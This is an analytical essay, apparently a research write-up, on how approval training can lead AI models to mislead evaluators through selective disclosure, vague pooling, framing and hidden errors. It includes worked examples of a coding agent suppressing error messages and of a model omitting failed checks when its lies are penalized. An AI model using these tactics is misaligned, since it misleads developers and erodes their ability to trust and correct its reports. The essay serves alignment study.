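Approval can therefore exceed the old cap only if the evaluator loses something. In the frozen example the approval rate is 0.97, so ε must be at least 0.97 × 0.5 − 0.30 = 0.185. A developer who lost that much on every patch would probably notice soon. A reward model loses nothing when it approves a broken patch, and a paid rater usually doesn't either, so neither has the developer's reason to change.

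*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) examines evaluators who learn from experience. In each round, the evaluator first uses past rounds to decide how she will respond to each message. The sender then chooses its policy, without commitment, and the evaluator gets some feedback on how her choice turned out. This order of moves resembles training, in which the policy adapts to an evaluator whose responses are already set.

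An evaluator has *no regret* if, in the long run, she does about as well on average as the best fixed rule for responding to messages. She has *no swap regret* if, in addition, she could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time she took it after a given message. Against any evaluator with no regret, the sender can get close to its commitment payoff with one fixed policy. If she also has no swap regret, the sender can't get much more than that payoff, even if it knows how she learns and changes its policy over time. If her average swap regret is 0.01, the sender could exceed the commitment payoff by an amount on the order of 0.01, or fall short of it by an amount on the order of 0.1.

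The stricter standard matters because some common learning rules have no regret but do have swap regret. Lin and Chen construct a case in which a sender does much better than its commitment payoff against an evaluator who favours whatever has worked best on average so far. She keeps relying on the old average while the sender changes its policy. The inequality above rules this out when the sender wants only approval and the evaluator can only approve or reject. With no regret, she must match every fixed rule, including rejecting everything, so her ε goes to zero. If she has more possible responses, she may lose this protection.

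When users have to learn the model's policy from experience, the best policy for the model can also change. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, model a receiver who counts how often each message has occurred with each state and acts on those counts. They bound how much worse the sender does with this receiver than with one who knows the policy. The bound shrinks as the receiver sees more cases and grows as her posterior approaches the point where she would change her decision. The policy that would be most persuasive if she knew it puts her posterior exactly at that point.

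Suppose a developer has seen whether 50 patches marked "passes" worked, and merges the next one if at least half did. If the model marks 3/7 of the broken patches "passes", the posterior is 0.5. There is then a 44% chance that fewer than half of the 50 worked, so the expected number of merges per 100 patches is 33, compared with 60 if the developer knew the policy. If the model marks only 2/7 of the broken patches "passes", the posterior is 0.6 and the chance of rejection is about 6%. The expected number of merges is then 47, compared with 50 if the developer knew the policy. Training with such developers should therefore favour policies that keep the posterior above the threshold by some margin.

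Small errors in the sender's favour also have limited effects. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) considers receivers who choose actions that are nearly the best. If each action is the single best one in some state, as with merging and rejecting, even mistakes that favour the sender barely raise its maximum payoff. For example, a developer whose posterior is never more than 0.05 too high will approve no more than 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67%, of patches. The frozen reward model did much worse because it made a large error, treating a 0.31 chance as 0.61.

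All these learning results require feedback about outcomes. In Probine and colleagues' model, the receiver sees the true state after every round. A developer who merges a broken patch may find out within days, but one who rejects a working patch may never learn that it worked. Someone who asks a model to explain a legal document might never learn whether the explanation was right. So experience can restore the cap for some tasks but not others, even with the same users and model.

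### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

If the evaluator does update correctly, the form of her feedback determines whether selective reporting pays. The previous section noted that a rater who scores each patch by her probability that it works gives no reward for selection. The same holds for any reward of the form c + d × (her posterior), with constants c and d, because the average posterior under any policy is

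Σ P(message) × P(works | message) = Σ P(works and message) = P(works) = p

where the sum runs over all messages. The average reward is therefore c + d × p whatever the policy, and the model can increase it only by writing more patches that work.

This equality fails when the verdict is yes or no, because the reward jumps at the threshold. The persuasion training that Cheng and You describe can reward selection in the same way, because the sender's payoff depends on which action the reader considers best.

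The proof applies only when the evaluator has adjusted to the current policy. The intermittent check shows what happens when the evaluator has not. Here "frozen" means the evaluator still takes "passes" to mean a 0.61 chance.

| Per 100 patches | Check run once | Best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Broken patches reported as "passes" | 19 | 67 |
| True chance that a "passes" patch works | 0.61 | 0.31 |
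| Merges, frozen evaluator | 49 | 97 |
| Merges, evaluator who has caught up | 49 | 0 |
| Average score, frozen evaluator | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Average score, evaluator who has caught up | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Asking raters for a probability instead of a verdict removes the reward for selection only if the probabilities are accurate. Against a frozen evaluator, the ten-run policy nearly doubles the average score without fixing any patches.

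Pairwise comparison, the usual method in approval training, can behave like either kind of feedback. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two answers' scores. If judges do choose this way, and the scores behind their choices are linear in the posterior, then with enough data the fitted scores are linear too, and a judge who updates correctly does not reward selection.

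The result is different if the judge always picks the answer more likely to be good. Suppose she compares two independently written patches, each with a 0.3 chance of working, and each model's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. One model reveals whether its patch works, and the other reveals nothing. The judge still gives the silent model's patch a 0.3 chance of working, so she picks it whenever she learns that the other patch is broken. The silent model therefore beats the fully honest one 70% of the time, even though the judge updates correctly and the two models are equally competent.

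Silence does less well against other opponents. If both models choose their policies strategically, there is an equilibrium in which each spreads the judge's posterior evenly between 0 and 0.6. A posterior of q then wins with probability q ÷ 0.6, up to a maximum of 1, and no policy with an average posterior of 0.3 can win more than half the time. Neither model leaves her more than 60% confident in a patch, even when its information shows that the patch works. Real judges' choices are noisier than this judge's, which should reduce the advantage of vagueness by an amount that depends on how they choose.

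### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

Lang and colleagues give the closest formal treatment of approval training with a poorly informed evaluator. They assume noisy comparisons of the linear kind, so the problems they find come from an evaluator whose beliefs don't adjust to the policy, rather than from a threshold.

In this model, an agent takes a series of actions, and the true value of the resulting sequence of states is called its return. The evaluator sees only observations, such as a log. She has a fixed belief about which sequences could have produced each log, and she compares logs by the return she expects given that belief. Each policy therefore has an average true return and an average apparent return, which is the return she expects from its logs. Training favours policies with a high apparent return.

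For each sequence, the *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the same in the other direction. Lang and colleagues then define two failures relative to a reference policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and also a higher apparent return.
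- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, but also a lower true return.

In the second case, the agent informs the evaluator better but gives up too much to do so. The paper compares this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

Their theorem takes a truly optimal policy as the reference. Assume that each state always produces the same observation, and that neither the truly optimal policy nor the one that training favours is best by the other's standard. Then the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short. For any policy,

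average overestimation − average underestimation = apparent return − true return

The favoured policy has a higher apparent return than the optimal policy and a lower true return, so the difference between apparent and true return is larger for the favoured policy. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the favoured policy must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both.

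One of their examples extends the software-installation case. An agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. It can use a command that hides error messages. Success adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Her suspicion is the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The table applies their formulas to two settings.

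| Plan after installing the driver | True return (50% chance of success) | Apparent return (suspicion 0.5) | True return (10% chance of success) | Apparent return (suspicion 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When success is 50% likely, the best plan is to make the attempt and show any errors, but training favours hiding them. When a failure is hidden, the evaluator thinks the agent may simply have stopped, so she overestimates the hiding plan by 1.5 points. This error, called deceptive inflation, disappears if her suspicion rises above 5/6. When success is only 10% likely, the agent should stop. But a very suspicious evaluator reads the resulting silence as a probable cover-up, so training favours an attempt that will very likely fail, because she can see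 from the log that the agent hid nothing. This second error, called overjustification, has no counterpart in the persuasion model of the previous section, where disclosure is possible without giving anything up.

Lang and colleagues also simulated the example with an artificial evaluator, a reward model fitted to its comparisons, and a policy optimized against that reward model. When the chance of success was 50%, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them at the level of suspicion the theory predicts. This confirms the calculation in a very small environment but doesn't show how a large language model would behave.

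The second setting shows that more suspicion does not always help, and sometimes no way of answering the comparisons leads training to the best option. In another example, an agent chooses among options A, B and C. To the evaluator, A always looks one way and B always looks another. C is the best choice and usually looks like B, but it occasionally produces the same result as A. No pattern of preferences leads training to C, because A produces the first look more reliably and B produces the second more reliably, so training selects whichever of those two has the look she prefers.

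An evaluator who knew the policy and updated her beliefs correctly would avoid these errors. If the agent always hides failures, she should treat every log that omits CUDA as a hidden failure. The apparent return of hiding then falls from 4.5 to its true value of 3.0, and showing errors looks better. Lang and colleagues prove that apparent and true returns are equal for every policy under these conditions, which extends the linear result above to whole sequences of actions. They regard the conditions as unrealistic.

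Their model is narrower than the persuasion problem in one respect, because observations depend on what happened, not on what the agent writes about it. The agent can hide an error only by running a different command. An AI model that writes its own report has more freedom, because it can choose among many true descriptions of the same work.

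## How true statements move a decision

Selective emphasis, coarsening and framing can each change a decision without a false statement. Some uses would sway even an evaluator who knows the model's signaling policy exactly, while others work only on a naive one.

### Showing the best of the evidence

Suppose a model has summarized a long document and then spot-checked its summary in five places. Each check comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if the summary is good and 0.4 if it is bad, independently of the others. Thirty percent of summaries are good, and the evaluator's approval threshold is 0.5. The model has room to mention two checks and always picks the two most favourable. It could truthfully write, "I compared the dates with the source and recalculated the totals, and both were correct," even if the other three checks found errors.

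A naive reader treats the two checks as a random pair:

P(good | two favourable) = 0.3 × 0.8² ÷ (0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.4²) = 0.192 ÷ 0.304 = 0.63

She approves. An evaluator who updates correctly knows that the model can show two favourable checks whenever at least two of the five came out well. The probability of that is

- for a good summary, 1 − 0.2⁵ − 5 × 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.993
- for a bad summary, 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.663

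Her posterior is therefore 0.3 × 0.993 ÷ (0.3 × 0.993 + 0.7 × 0.663) = 0.39, and she rejects.

Out of 100 summaries, the naive reader approves 76, of which only 30 (39%) are good. She is right about 53% of the time, but would have been right 70% of the time if she had ignored the model and rejected everything. Her approval rate exceeds the 60% cap for a correct updater. The same policy gets no approvals from a correct updater. With that reader, the model would have done better to pick two checks at random, since both readers would then approve 30% of summaries and be right 78% of the time.

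The damage depends on how many checks the model can choose from. The naive reader's posterior after two favourable checks is 0.63 in every row below.

| Checks to choose from | Correct posterior after two favourable checks | Summaries the naive reader approves | Share of her decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 30% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 52% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.39 | 76% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 97% | 33% |

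When the model chooses which two of three checks to report, even a reader who updates correctly approves, so this mild selection raises the approval rate from 30% to 52% without any mistake on her part. With five or more checks to choose from, selection raises approval only if the reader naively assumes that the model picked the two at random. In the five-check case, partial suspicion is enough to protect her, because she rejects unless she thinks the chance of a random pick is above about 67%.

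*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) shows that a naive reader, who simply averages the evidence in front of her, applies Bayes' rule correctly but to a wrong model of the sender, in which the choice of what to show has nothing to do with the state or with what the evidence says. The paper also notes that such a reader may count repetitions as independent confirmations. Emphasis can therefore mislead her even when a report omits nothing. Suppose a test passes every working patch and 80% of broken ones. One pass should raise the probability that the patch works from 0.30 to 0.35. If a report describes the same pass in four ways ("it compiles", "the build succeeds", "the package installs", "the service starts") and the reader counts four separate tests, her posterior is 0.51 and she merges the patch.

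Selection can also help an evaluator who updates correctly. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) identifies conditions under which evidence is more informative when it has been selected and the evaluator expects this. For example, favourable evidence may be rare but hard for a bad answer to produce. If each item is favourable with probability 0.3 for a good answer and 0.02 for a bad one, an evaluator who sees one random item decides correctly 78% of the time, compared with 88% if she sees the best of five.

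### How readers handle selected evidence

Human readers fall between the two extremes. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. After seeing one number, they guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them mainly the numbers that agreed with their guess, and they knew this rule. In one task the visible numbers were 150, 110, 150 and 110, so the two hidden ones had to be below 100. Allowing for that gives an estimate of 110, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. The median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw stand-ins for the hidden numbers.

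For 60% of participants, the most common pattern was either a full correction or none at all, rather than a partial one. Feedback after earlier rounds didn't reduce the error, but an on-screen reminder of the numbers people could not see cut it by about half. Enke concludes that the hidden numbers often never came to mind. If so, a model's readers may need a prompt to think about omissions more than practice at correcting for them.

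*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a game closer to the five-check example, with 414 students. The sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and drew balls from it, and the reader stated how likely red was. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. When the sender had only one ball and showed an A, readers put the chance of red at 0.82 on average, which is what Bayes' rule gives for an unselected ball. When the sender picked one ball out of 50 to show, the average after an A fell to 0.64. If every sender had shown the best ball, the correct answer would have been about 0.50, because nearly every sender with a yellow urn would also have had an A to show. Some senders were less selective, but even given what senders actually did, readers' guesses in this treatment were about 10 percentage points too high on average.

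The students knew how many balls the sender had drawn. An evaluator reading a model's report usually has no comparable number, so she has less information to correct her judgment with.

### Why silence doesn't bring everything out

According to a classic argument in economics, no one should gain by leaving information out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose answers have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common. The model has accurate information about the quality and can attach proof of it or attach nothing, and its reward is the evaluator's estimate of the quality. If no answer came with proof, she would estimate 3, so the model would get a higher reward by attaching proof to answers of quality 4 and 5. Once those come with proof, answers without it have an average quality of 2, so attaching proof also raises the reward for quality 3. The average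 without proof then falls to 1.5, so attaching proof raises the reward for quality 2 as well. Only answers of quality 1 are left without proof, and the evaluator infers their quality. Economists call this *unraveling*.

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) lists two conditions for the result: disclosure carries no penalty, and the evaluator knows the sender is informed. A small penalty is enough to stop the process early. If attaching proof lowers the model's score by 0.6 points, perhaps because training penalizes long answers, the model won't attach proof to an answer of quality 2, since doing so would add only 0.5 points before the penalty.

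Doubt about whether the sender has anything to show matters more for AI reports. Suppose that 60 of every 100 patches work, so a developer with a threshold of 0.5 would merge them all unread. Some patches have a conclusive test log. The model attaches the log if the patch passed and omits it if the patch failed. If every patch has a log, a missing log proves that the patch is broken, and the developer merges only the 60 that work. If only a share α of patches have one, a missing log could simply mean that there never was one. Bénabou and Vellodi, in *(Pro-)Social Learning and Strategic Disclosure*, give the general formula for the posterior after silence, which here becomes

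P(works | no log) = (1 − α) × 0.6 ÷ ((1 − α) + α × 0.4)

With α = 0.3, the result is 0.51. The developer merges all 100 patches, including 12 for which the model has a failing log. She knows the policy and has updated correctly, but she can't tell those 12 from the 70 that never had a log. Once α exceeds one third, she starts rejecting patches shown without logs.

The economist Ronald Dye first made this point in 1985. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* illustrates it with a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. A developer who asks a model for a patch is often in the buyers' position, because she doesn't know which checks the model ran.

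Unraveling also fails when the report has limited room. In Farina and colleagues' experiment, senders who could have shown all their balls left about a third of the slots empty, and an empty slot can make a reader suspicious. Senders with 10 or 50 balls to choose from filled at least 95% of their slots. A rule against leaving slots empty would have changed almost nothing for them, because the balls they left out were ones that didn't fit.

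A reader who watches for suspiciously perfect reports may still be misled. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), when readers can't verify whether a sender has left data out, the sender does nearly as well as possible by claiming a somewhat better state than the true one and showing data in the proportions that state would produce. If good summaries pass 80% of their checks, a report of four passes and one minor failure looks like a report on a good summary, even if the model ran 15 checks and most failed.

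People may also infer too little from what a report does include. In the laboratory experiment of *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, some senders could disclose two attributes of a product instead of one. Readers were not more suspicious when these senders disclosed only one of the two, although senders expected them to be.

### One message for several states

As an example of coarsening, suppose a model has an internal estimate of the chance that its answer is right. The estimate is 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 or 0.1, each for a quarter of answers, and it is accurate. If the model reported the number, an evaluator with a threshold of 0.5 would approve the top two groups, which is half of all answers. Suppose instead that it writes "I'm fairly confident in this answer" for the top three groups. A correct updater's posterior after that message is the average over the cases it covers:

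(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.6

She approves 75% of answers. The sentence is vague, but few people would call it false, at least for the upper two groups. The model could extend it to three quarters of the lowest group before the average fell to 0.5, which would raise the approval rate to 94%. This is *pooling* at the threshold, which the most persuasive policy against a correct updater also uses. It works even when the reader isn't naive, because approval depends only on the average of the cases in the pool.

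Vagueness makes the evaluator's decisions less accurate. She would decide correctly 77.5% of the time with exact numbers, 67.5% with the vague message for the top three groups, and 52.5% with the pool at its largest, the same rate as if she rejected everything unread.

Every summary pools cases to some extent, and most of this pooling is harmless. Using "fairly confident" for both 0.9 and 0.6 does not harm this evaluator, because she would approve either. The harm starts when the phrase also covers the 0.3 group, which she would reject if she could see it separately. A vague message therefore harms a reader only when it joins cases she would treat differently, and which cases those are depends on her threshold. A reader with a threshold of 0.7, such as a doctor checking a dose, is already worse off when 0.9 and 0.6 share a message.

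Coarse messages also save attention, and regulators sometimes require them for that reason. Farina and colleagues mention nutrition labels and bond ratings, and note that such formats always lose information. It therefore matters who decides where one category ends and the next begins. In Kamenica's school example, employers can interpret coarse grades correctly because the grading policy is public. A model's readers have no published rule for when it uses "fairly confident". If they take the phrase in its everyday sense, say as a probability of 0.8, without adjusting for how the model uses it, the model can attach it to every answer and get them all approved.

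The unraveling argument applies to vagueness too, since a reader might ask why the model didn't give a number. But as in Dai and colleagues' model, a sender facing a yes-or-no verdict has no reason to reveal more once it has approval. If the reward rose with the evaluator's confidence, a model whose estimate is 0.9 would state the number. Vague answers would then cover only the estimates of 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.45, so vagueness would start to look bad.

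### Wording that shifts the starting point

"97 of the 100 tests pass" and "three of the 100 tests fail" convey the same facts. If a model would choose the first wording whatever the quality of the patch, a reader who knows this and updates correctly learns nothing from the choice. The framing can therefore change a reader's decision only if she updates incorrectly or doesn't know that the model always writes this way.

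*Information Design With Large Language Models* treats framing as a change of prior. The sender chooses a frame before learning the state, and the frame gives the reader a new prior that need not follow from Bayes' rule. The sender then sends a signal that depends on the state, and the reader updates correctly from the new prior. In the paper's running example, the frame is a clothing brand's slogan, which sets customers' expectations of a whole product line, and the signals are discounts that vary by product and tell customers something about each one.

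A coding model's counterpart might be to open every report with "Here is the finished fix" instead of "Here is a fix to try". The paper's definition requires the opening to be the same whether or not the patch works. If the model wrote "finished" more often about working patches, the word would carry information and count as a signal.

Suppose 30 of every 100 patches work, but the framing in the opening line raises the developer's prior that a patch works to p′. She then accepts a "merge" recommendation as long as it covers no more than a share p′ ÷ (1 − p′) of the broken patches.

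| Developer's prior after framing | Merges per 100, framing alone | Merges per 100, framing plus the best selection of facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 60 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 77 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 87 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 |

On its own, the opening line has no effect until it moves the developer's prior far enough to reach the threshold. When it is combined with selection, every small shift in the prior gets more broken patches merged. *Information Design With Large Language Models* proves both patterns for its general model. The sender's payoff can jump with a tiny change in the induced prior if the signaling policy stays fixed, but it changes continuously if the sender adjusts both together. Finding even an approximately best frame for a fixed signaling policy is also computationally hard in the worst case, while the joint problem is easier to approximate. Framing is therefore riskier alone than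 when it supplements selection. The paper's experiments use language models as stand-ins for consumers, so they don't show how far an opening line would move a real developer's prior.

Wording can also change how a reader interprets evidence. *The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) models a persuader who offers a way to interpret upcoming news. The reader accepts the interpretation if it correctly predicts how often each kind of news appears overall. Suppose 60% of patches work, and a warning appears for every broken patch and no working one. An AI model might say that "this warning shows up on about 40% of patches, whatever their quality". The frequency is right, so a reader who checks only that accepts the explanation. When the warning appears, she still believes the patch has a 60% chance of working, and she merges every broken patch. But "whatever their quality" is false,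 so a model limited to true statements could only hint at it.

### Evaluators who update by a different rule

Evaluators may also misjudge evidence in ways unrelated to selection or wording. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study readers whose belief is a fixed function, called a distortion function, of the correct posterior. The graphical method for finding the best policy still works for such readers. The sender still plots its payoff against the correct posterior, but calculates that payoff from the action that the distorted belief leads to.

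One such rule is *conservative updating*, in which the reader moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct posterior

With χ = 0.2 and a prior of 0.3, she reaches a belief of 0.5 only when the correct posterior is 0.55. Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025) found conservatism in an experiment. Participants acted as if they had missed 28% of the signals, and they misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs.

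A rule due to the economist David Grether puts exponents on the two ingredients of Bayes' rule. For a yes-or-no state it is

belief odds = (likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^α

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the message is if the answer is good than if it is bad. A reader who updates correctly has α = β = 1. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* that α below 1 means the reader neglects the base rate, and β below 1 means she draws too little from the evidence.

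The table applies these rules to the coding case, with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. The model's policy is the most persuasive one possible given the developer's rule. Its approval rate is 0.3 divided by the correct posterior needed for approval.

| Developer's rule | Correct posterior needed for a merge | Merges per 100 | Share of her decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct updating | 0.50 | 60 | 70% |
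| Conservative, χ = 0.2 | 0.55 | 55 | 75% |
| Neglects the base rate, α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.40 | 76 | 54% |
| Underreacts to evidence, α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.70 | 43 | 87% |

The two developers who react too little make better decisions than the one who updates correctly, because the model has to give them stronger evidence. Similarly, De Clippel and Zhang find that a customer biased against a product may do better on average than an unbiased one. But underreaction can lead to worse decisions when the evidence is selected honestly. After two randomly chosen favourable checks in the summary example, the correct posterior is 0.63, but a reader with β = 0.5 reaches only 0.46 and rejects. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that no two rules with invertible distortion functions can be ranked across all decisions and payoffs, so correct updating is neither always harder nor always easier to exploit than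 the alternatives.

A reader who neglects the base rate discounts her prior each time she updates, so even a message that carries no information can change her belief. With α = 0.5, one such message moves her from 0.30 to 0.40, and a second moves her to 0.45. Splitting a report into several messages can therefore change her belief, though it would make no difference to a correct updater who sees the same facts in the end. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) studies step-by-step persuasion of such biased receivers.

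Selection neglect lies outside this framework because a distortion function must give one belief for each correct posterior. After two favourable checks, the naive reader's belief is 0.63 whether the correct posterior is 0.39 (five checks to choose from) or 0.31 (ten). But she could hold a different belief after seeing a single mixed result for which the correct posterior is also 0.39. De Clippel and Zhang exclude readers who treat correlated evidence as independent for the same kind of reason, and they cite work showing that a sender can get almost everything it wants from such readers.

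When the evaluator is a language model, it may update fairly well on the evidence it receives. Cheng and colleagues gave models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Without special instructions, large models came moderately close to Bayes' rule, while small ones were noisier. The models eventually received all the evidence in each case, so the test doesn't show whether they would allow for evidence that a sender had left out.

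### Does persuading a correct updater mislead her?

A report misleads a naive reader, on any reasonable definition, if it leaves her believing there is a 0.63 probability that a patch works when the evidence supports 0.39. People disagree about whether a developer who knows the model's policy is also misled. Her posterior after reading "passes A" is exactly 0.5, and she merges 60 patches, of which 30 work.

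Kamenica notes that someone who updates correctly has well-calibrated beliefs, so on one view nothing misleading has happened. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this point using the standard model of signaling, in which a message means whatever update it justifies. If someone says "dog" while pointing at a dog four times out of five and at a tree the fifth time, the word may mean "dog with probability 0.8". By that reasoning, "passes A" means "this patch has an even chance of working", and the developer has understood it correctly.

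The opposing view judges each message on its own, so "passes A" misleads whenever the model knows that the patch failed check B. Ordinary moral judgment seems to count such omissions as deceptive. In two of Farina and colleagues' treatments, 9% and 17% of senders held back their best evidence when it would have suggested the wrong conclusion, even though this cost them money. The researchers call these senders "deception averse". But the readers in that experiment were too trusting, so the senders may have been protecting them from a mistake that someone who updated correctly would not make.

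Whether an omission can be defended depends partly on what the speaker believes. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers a persuader who sincerely and reasonably believes a conclusion but leaves out a true fact for fear that it would mislead the listener into rejecting it. A coding model would fit this description if it omitted a failed test because it had good grounds to think the test itself was faulty. The omission might leave the developer with a more accurate belief than full disclosure would. Hiding a failure that the model has good reason to take seriously is harder to defend.

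If each message is judged against the model's information, a model that runs both checks and reports only A misleads the developer about 30 patches in every 100. A model that runs only A, because training favoured a lax check, misleads her about none, since it has no better information to contradict. Yet both models write the same reports, and she merges the same 30 broken patches. Judging by calibration treats the models alike, but it clears both, even though running and reporting check B would have prevented all 30 merges. And it clears them only if she knows the policy. A developer who believes that "passes A" means a 0.61 chance, when it really means 0.5, has a false belief by either standard.

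## Why training would find such policies

The policies in the previous sections earn more approval than full disclosure, but that alone doesn't show that training will find them. An information designer works out the best policy in advance, whereas training only makes high-scoring reports more likely. The outcome therefore depends on how often the starting model writes a given kind of report and how much extra reward that kind earns.

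*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates the size of this effect. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false, but its main theorem applies to any behaviour that can be given a bounded score. The behaviour we consider here is leaving out a decisive unfavourable fact, such as a failed check B.

### Reweighting the starting model

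The policy that exactly maximizes the training objective given earlier, average reward − β × (distance from the starting model), has a simple form:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(k × reward) ÷ Z

Here k equals 1 ÷ β and measures optimization pressure. Z is the average of e^(k × reward) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. From this formula, Shapira and colleagues derive the change in any behaviour:

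change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(behaviour, e^(k × reward)) ÷ Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers to a single prompt. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that answers showing the behaviour have a higher average e^(k × reward) than the others. The formula does not include the model's reasons for the behaviour, so an omission that began as a habit of writing short reports becomes more common just as fast as one meant to hide a failure, if both earn the same reward.

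Suppose a patch has failed check B, and the starting model omits this from 20% of its reports. Reports that omit it earn one more unit of reward than reports that mention it. At a pressure of 1, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (e − 1) = 0.27 and Z is 0.2 × e + 0.8 = 1.34. The omission rate therefore rises by 0.27 / 1.34 = 0.20, to about 40%. Equivalently, each unit of pressure multiplies the odds of omission by e, so the rate is 65% at a pressure of 2 and 83% at 3.

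In the standard reward model, if the report with the omission scores one unit higher, judges choose it 73% of the time, which is not a large preference.

When pressure is weak, the average rewards are enough to predict the direction of change. For a behaviour with starting rate p, the change is approximately

k × p × (1 − p) × (average reward with the behaviour − average reward without it)

With the numbers above and a pressure of 0.1, this gives a rise of 1.6 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 1.65.

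*Best-of-N* sampling, in which the model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, has the same effect without changing the weights. The behaviour's rate changes by N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Suppose 20% of the starting model's reports omit the failure, and every report that omits it outscores every report that mentions it. The developer then keeps a report that omits the failure unless all N reports mention it. This happens at a rate of 1 − 0.8^N, which is 59% for four samples and 83% for eight.

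### Obvious and subtle omissions

Under stronger pressure, a behaviour's average reward can wrongly predict whether training will make it more or less common. Shapira and colleagues show that a behaviour can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward, because a few large losses outweigh many narrow wins. They also show that the effect of training can reverse as pressure rises, because e^(k × reward) gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring answers.

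Both effects matter for omissions, since some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose that four fifths of the model's omissions are subtle, and judges prefer them to a full report 70% of the time. The rest are obvious, perhaps because the report has a heading for check B with nothing under it, and judges prefer those only 3% of the time. Omissions then win 57% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is slightly below that of full reports, so very weak pressure makes omissions slightly rarer.

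At a pressure of 1, omissions rise from 20% to 32% of reports. Obvious omissions fall from 4% to 0.1%, while subtle ones double from 16% to 32%. A developer who looked only for obvious omissions would conclude that training had fixed the problem. The model didn't have to work out which omissions judges would notice, because training on the judges' choices made obvious omissions rarer and subtle ones more common.

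### When false statements cost more than omissions

The same formula shows what happens when developers penalize false statements but not omissions. Suppose again that check B has failed. The starting model discloses the failure in 70% of reports, omits it in 20%, and falsely states that the patch passed in 10%. The reward is 0 for disclosure, 1 for omission and 2 for a false statement, since a claimed pass reassures the reader more than silence. A detected false statement incurs a penalty of 3 units. At a pressure of 3, the results depend on how well detection works.

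| Treatment of false statements | Discloses the failure | Leaves it out | Falsely claims a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before training | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| No penalty | 2% | 9% | 90% |
| Penalty on every false statement | 15% | 85% | under 1% |
| Penalty on a random half | 14% | 78% | 9% |
| Penalty only on one recognizable half | 3% | 16% | 81% |

(Rounding makes some rows add up to slightly more or less than 100%.)

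With a penalty on every false statement, lying almost disappears, and omission rises from 9% to 85%. Disclosure rises too, but only from 2% to 15%. The penalty frees up probability that false statements would have taken, and omission and disclosure share it according to their odds:

P(omit) ÷ P(disclose) = starting ratio × e^(k × (reward for omitting − reward for disclosing))

This ratio doesn't depend on the penalty on lying. Here it equals (0.2 ÷ 0.7) × e³, or about 5.7, so omission replaces 85% of any false statements that the penalty removes. This is the *substitution argument*: if evaluators catch false sentences but not missing ones, training on approval shifts policies from lying towards omission.

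The argument depends on two conditions. The starting model must sometimes omit unfavourable facts, and omission must score higher than disclosure. If the starting model never left out a failed check, all the probability lost by lying would go to disclosure. If omission and disclosure scored the same, their ratio would stay at its starting value of 2 to 7, and most reports would mention the failure. The first condition is easy to meet, because a starting model will sometimes leave out something important. The second depends on the evaluators, and a developer can check it by having them score the same report with and without the unfavourable fact.

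The last two rows of the table have the same detection rate but different results. When a random half of false statements incur the penalty, every false statement has an expected reward of 0.5, which is less than an omission earns. When detection works only for one recognizable kind of false statement, such as claims about tests that the evaluator can rerun, training shifts the policy toward the other kind, which still earns the full 2 units.

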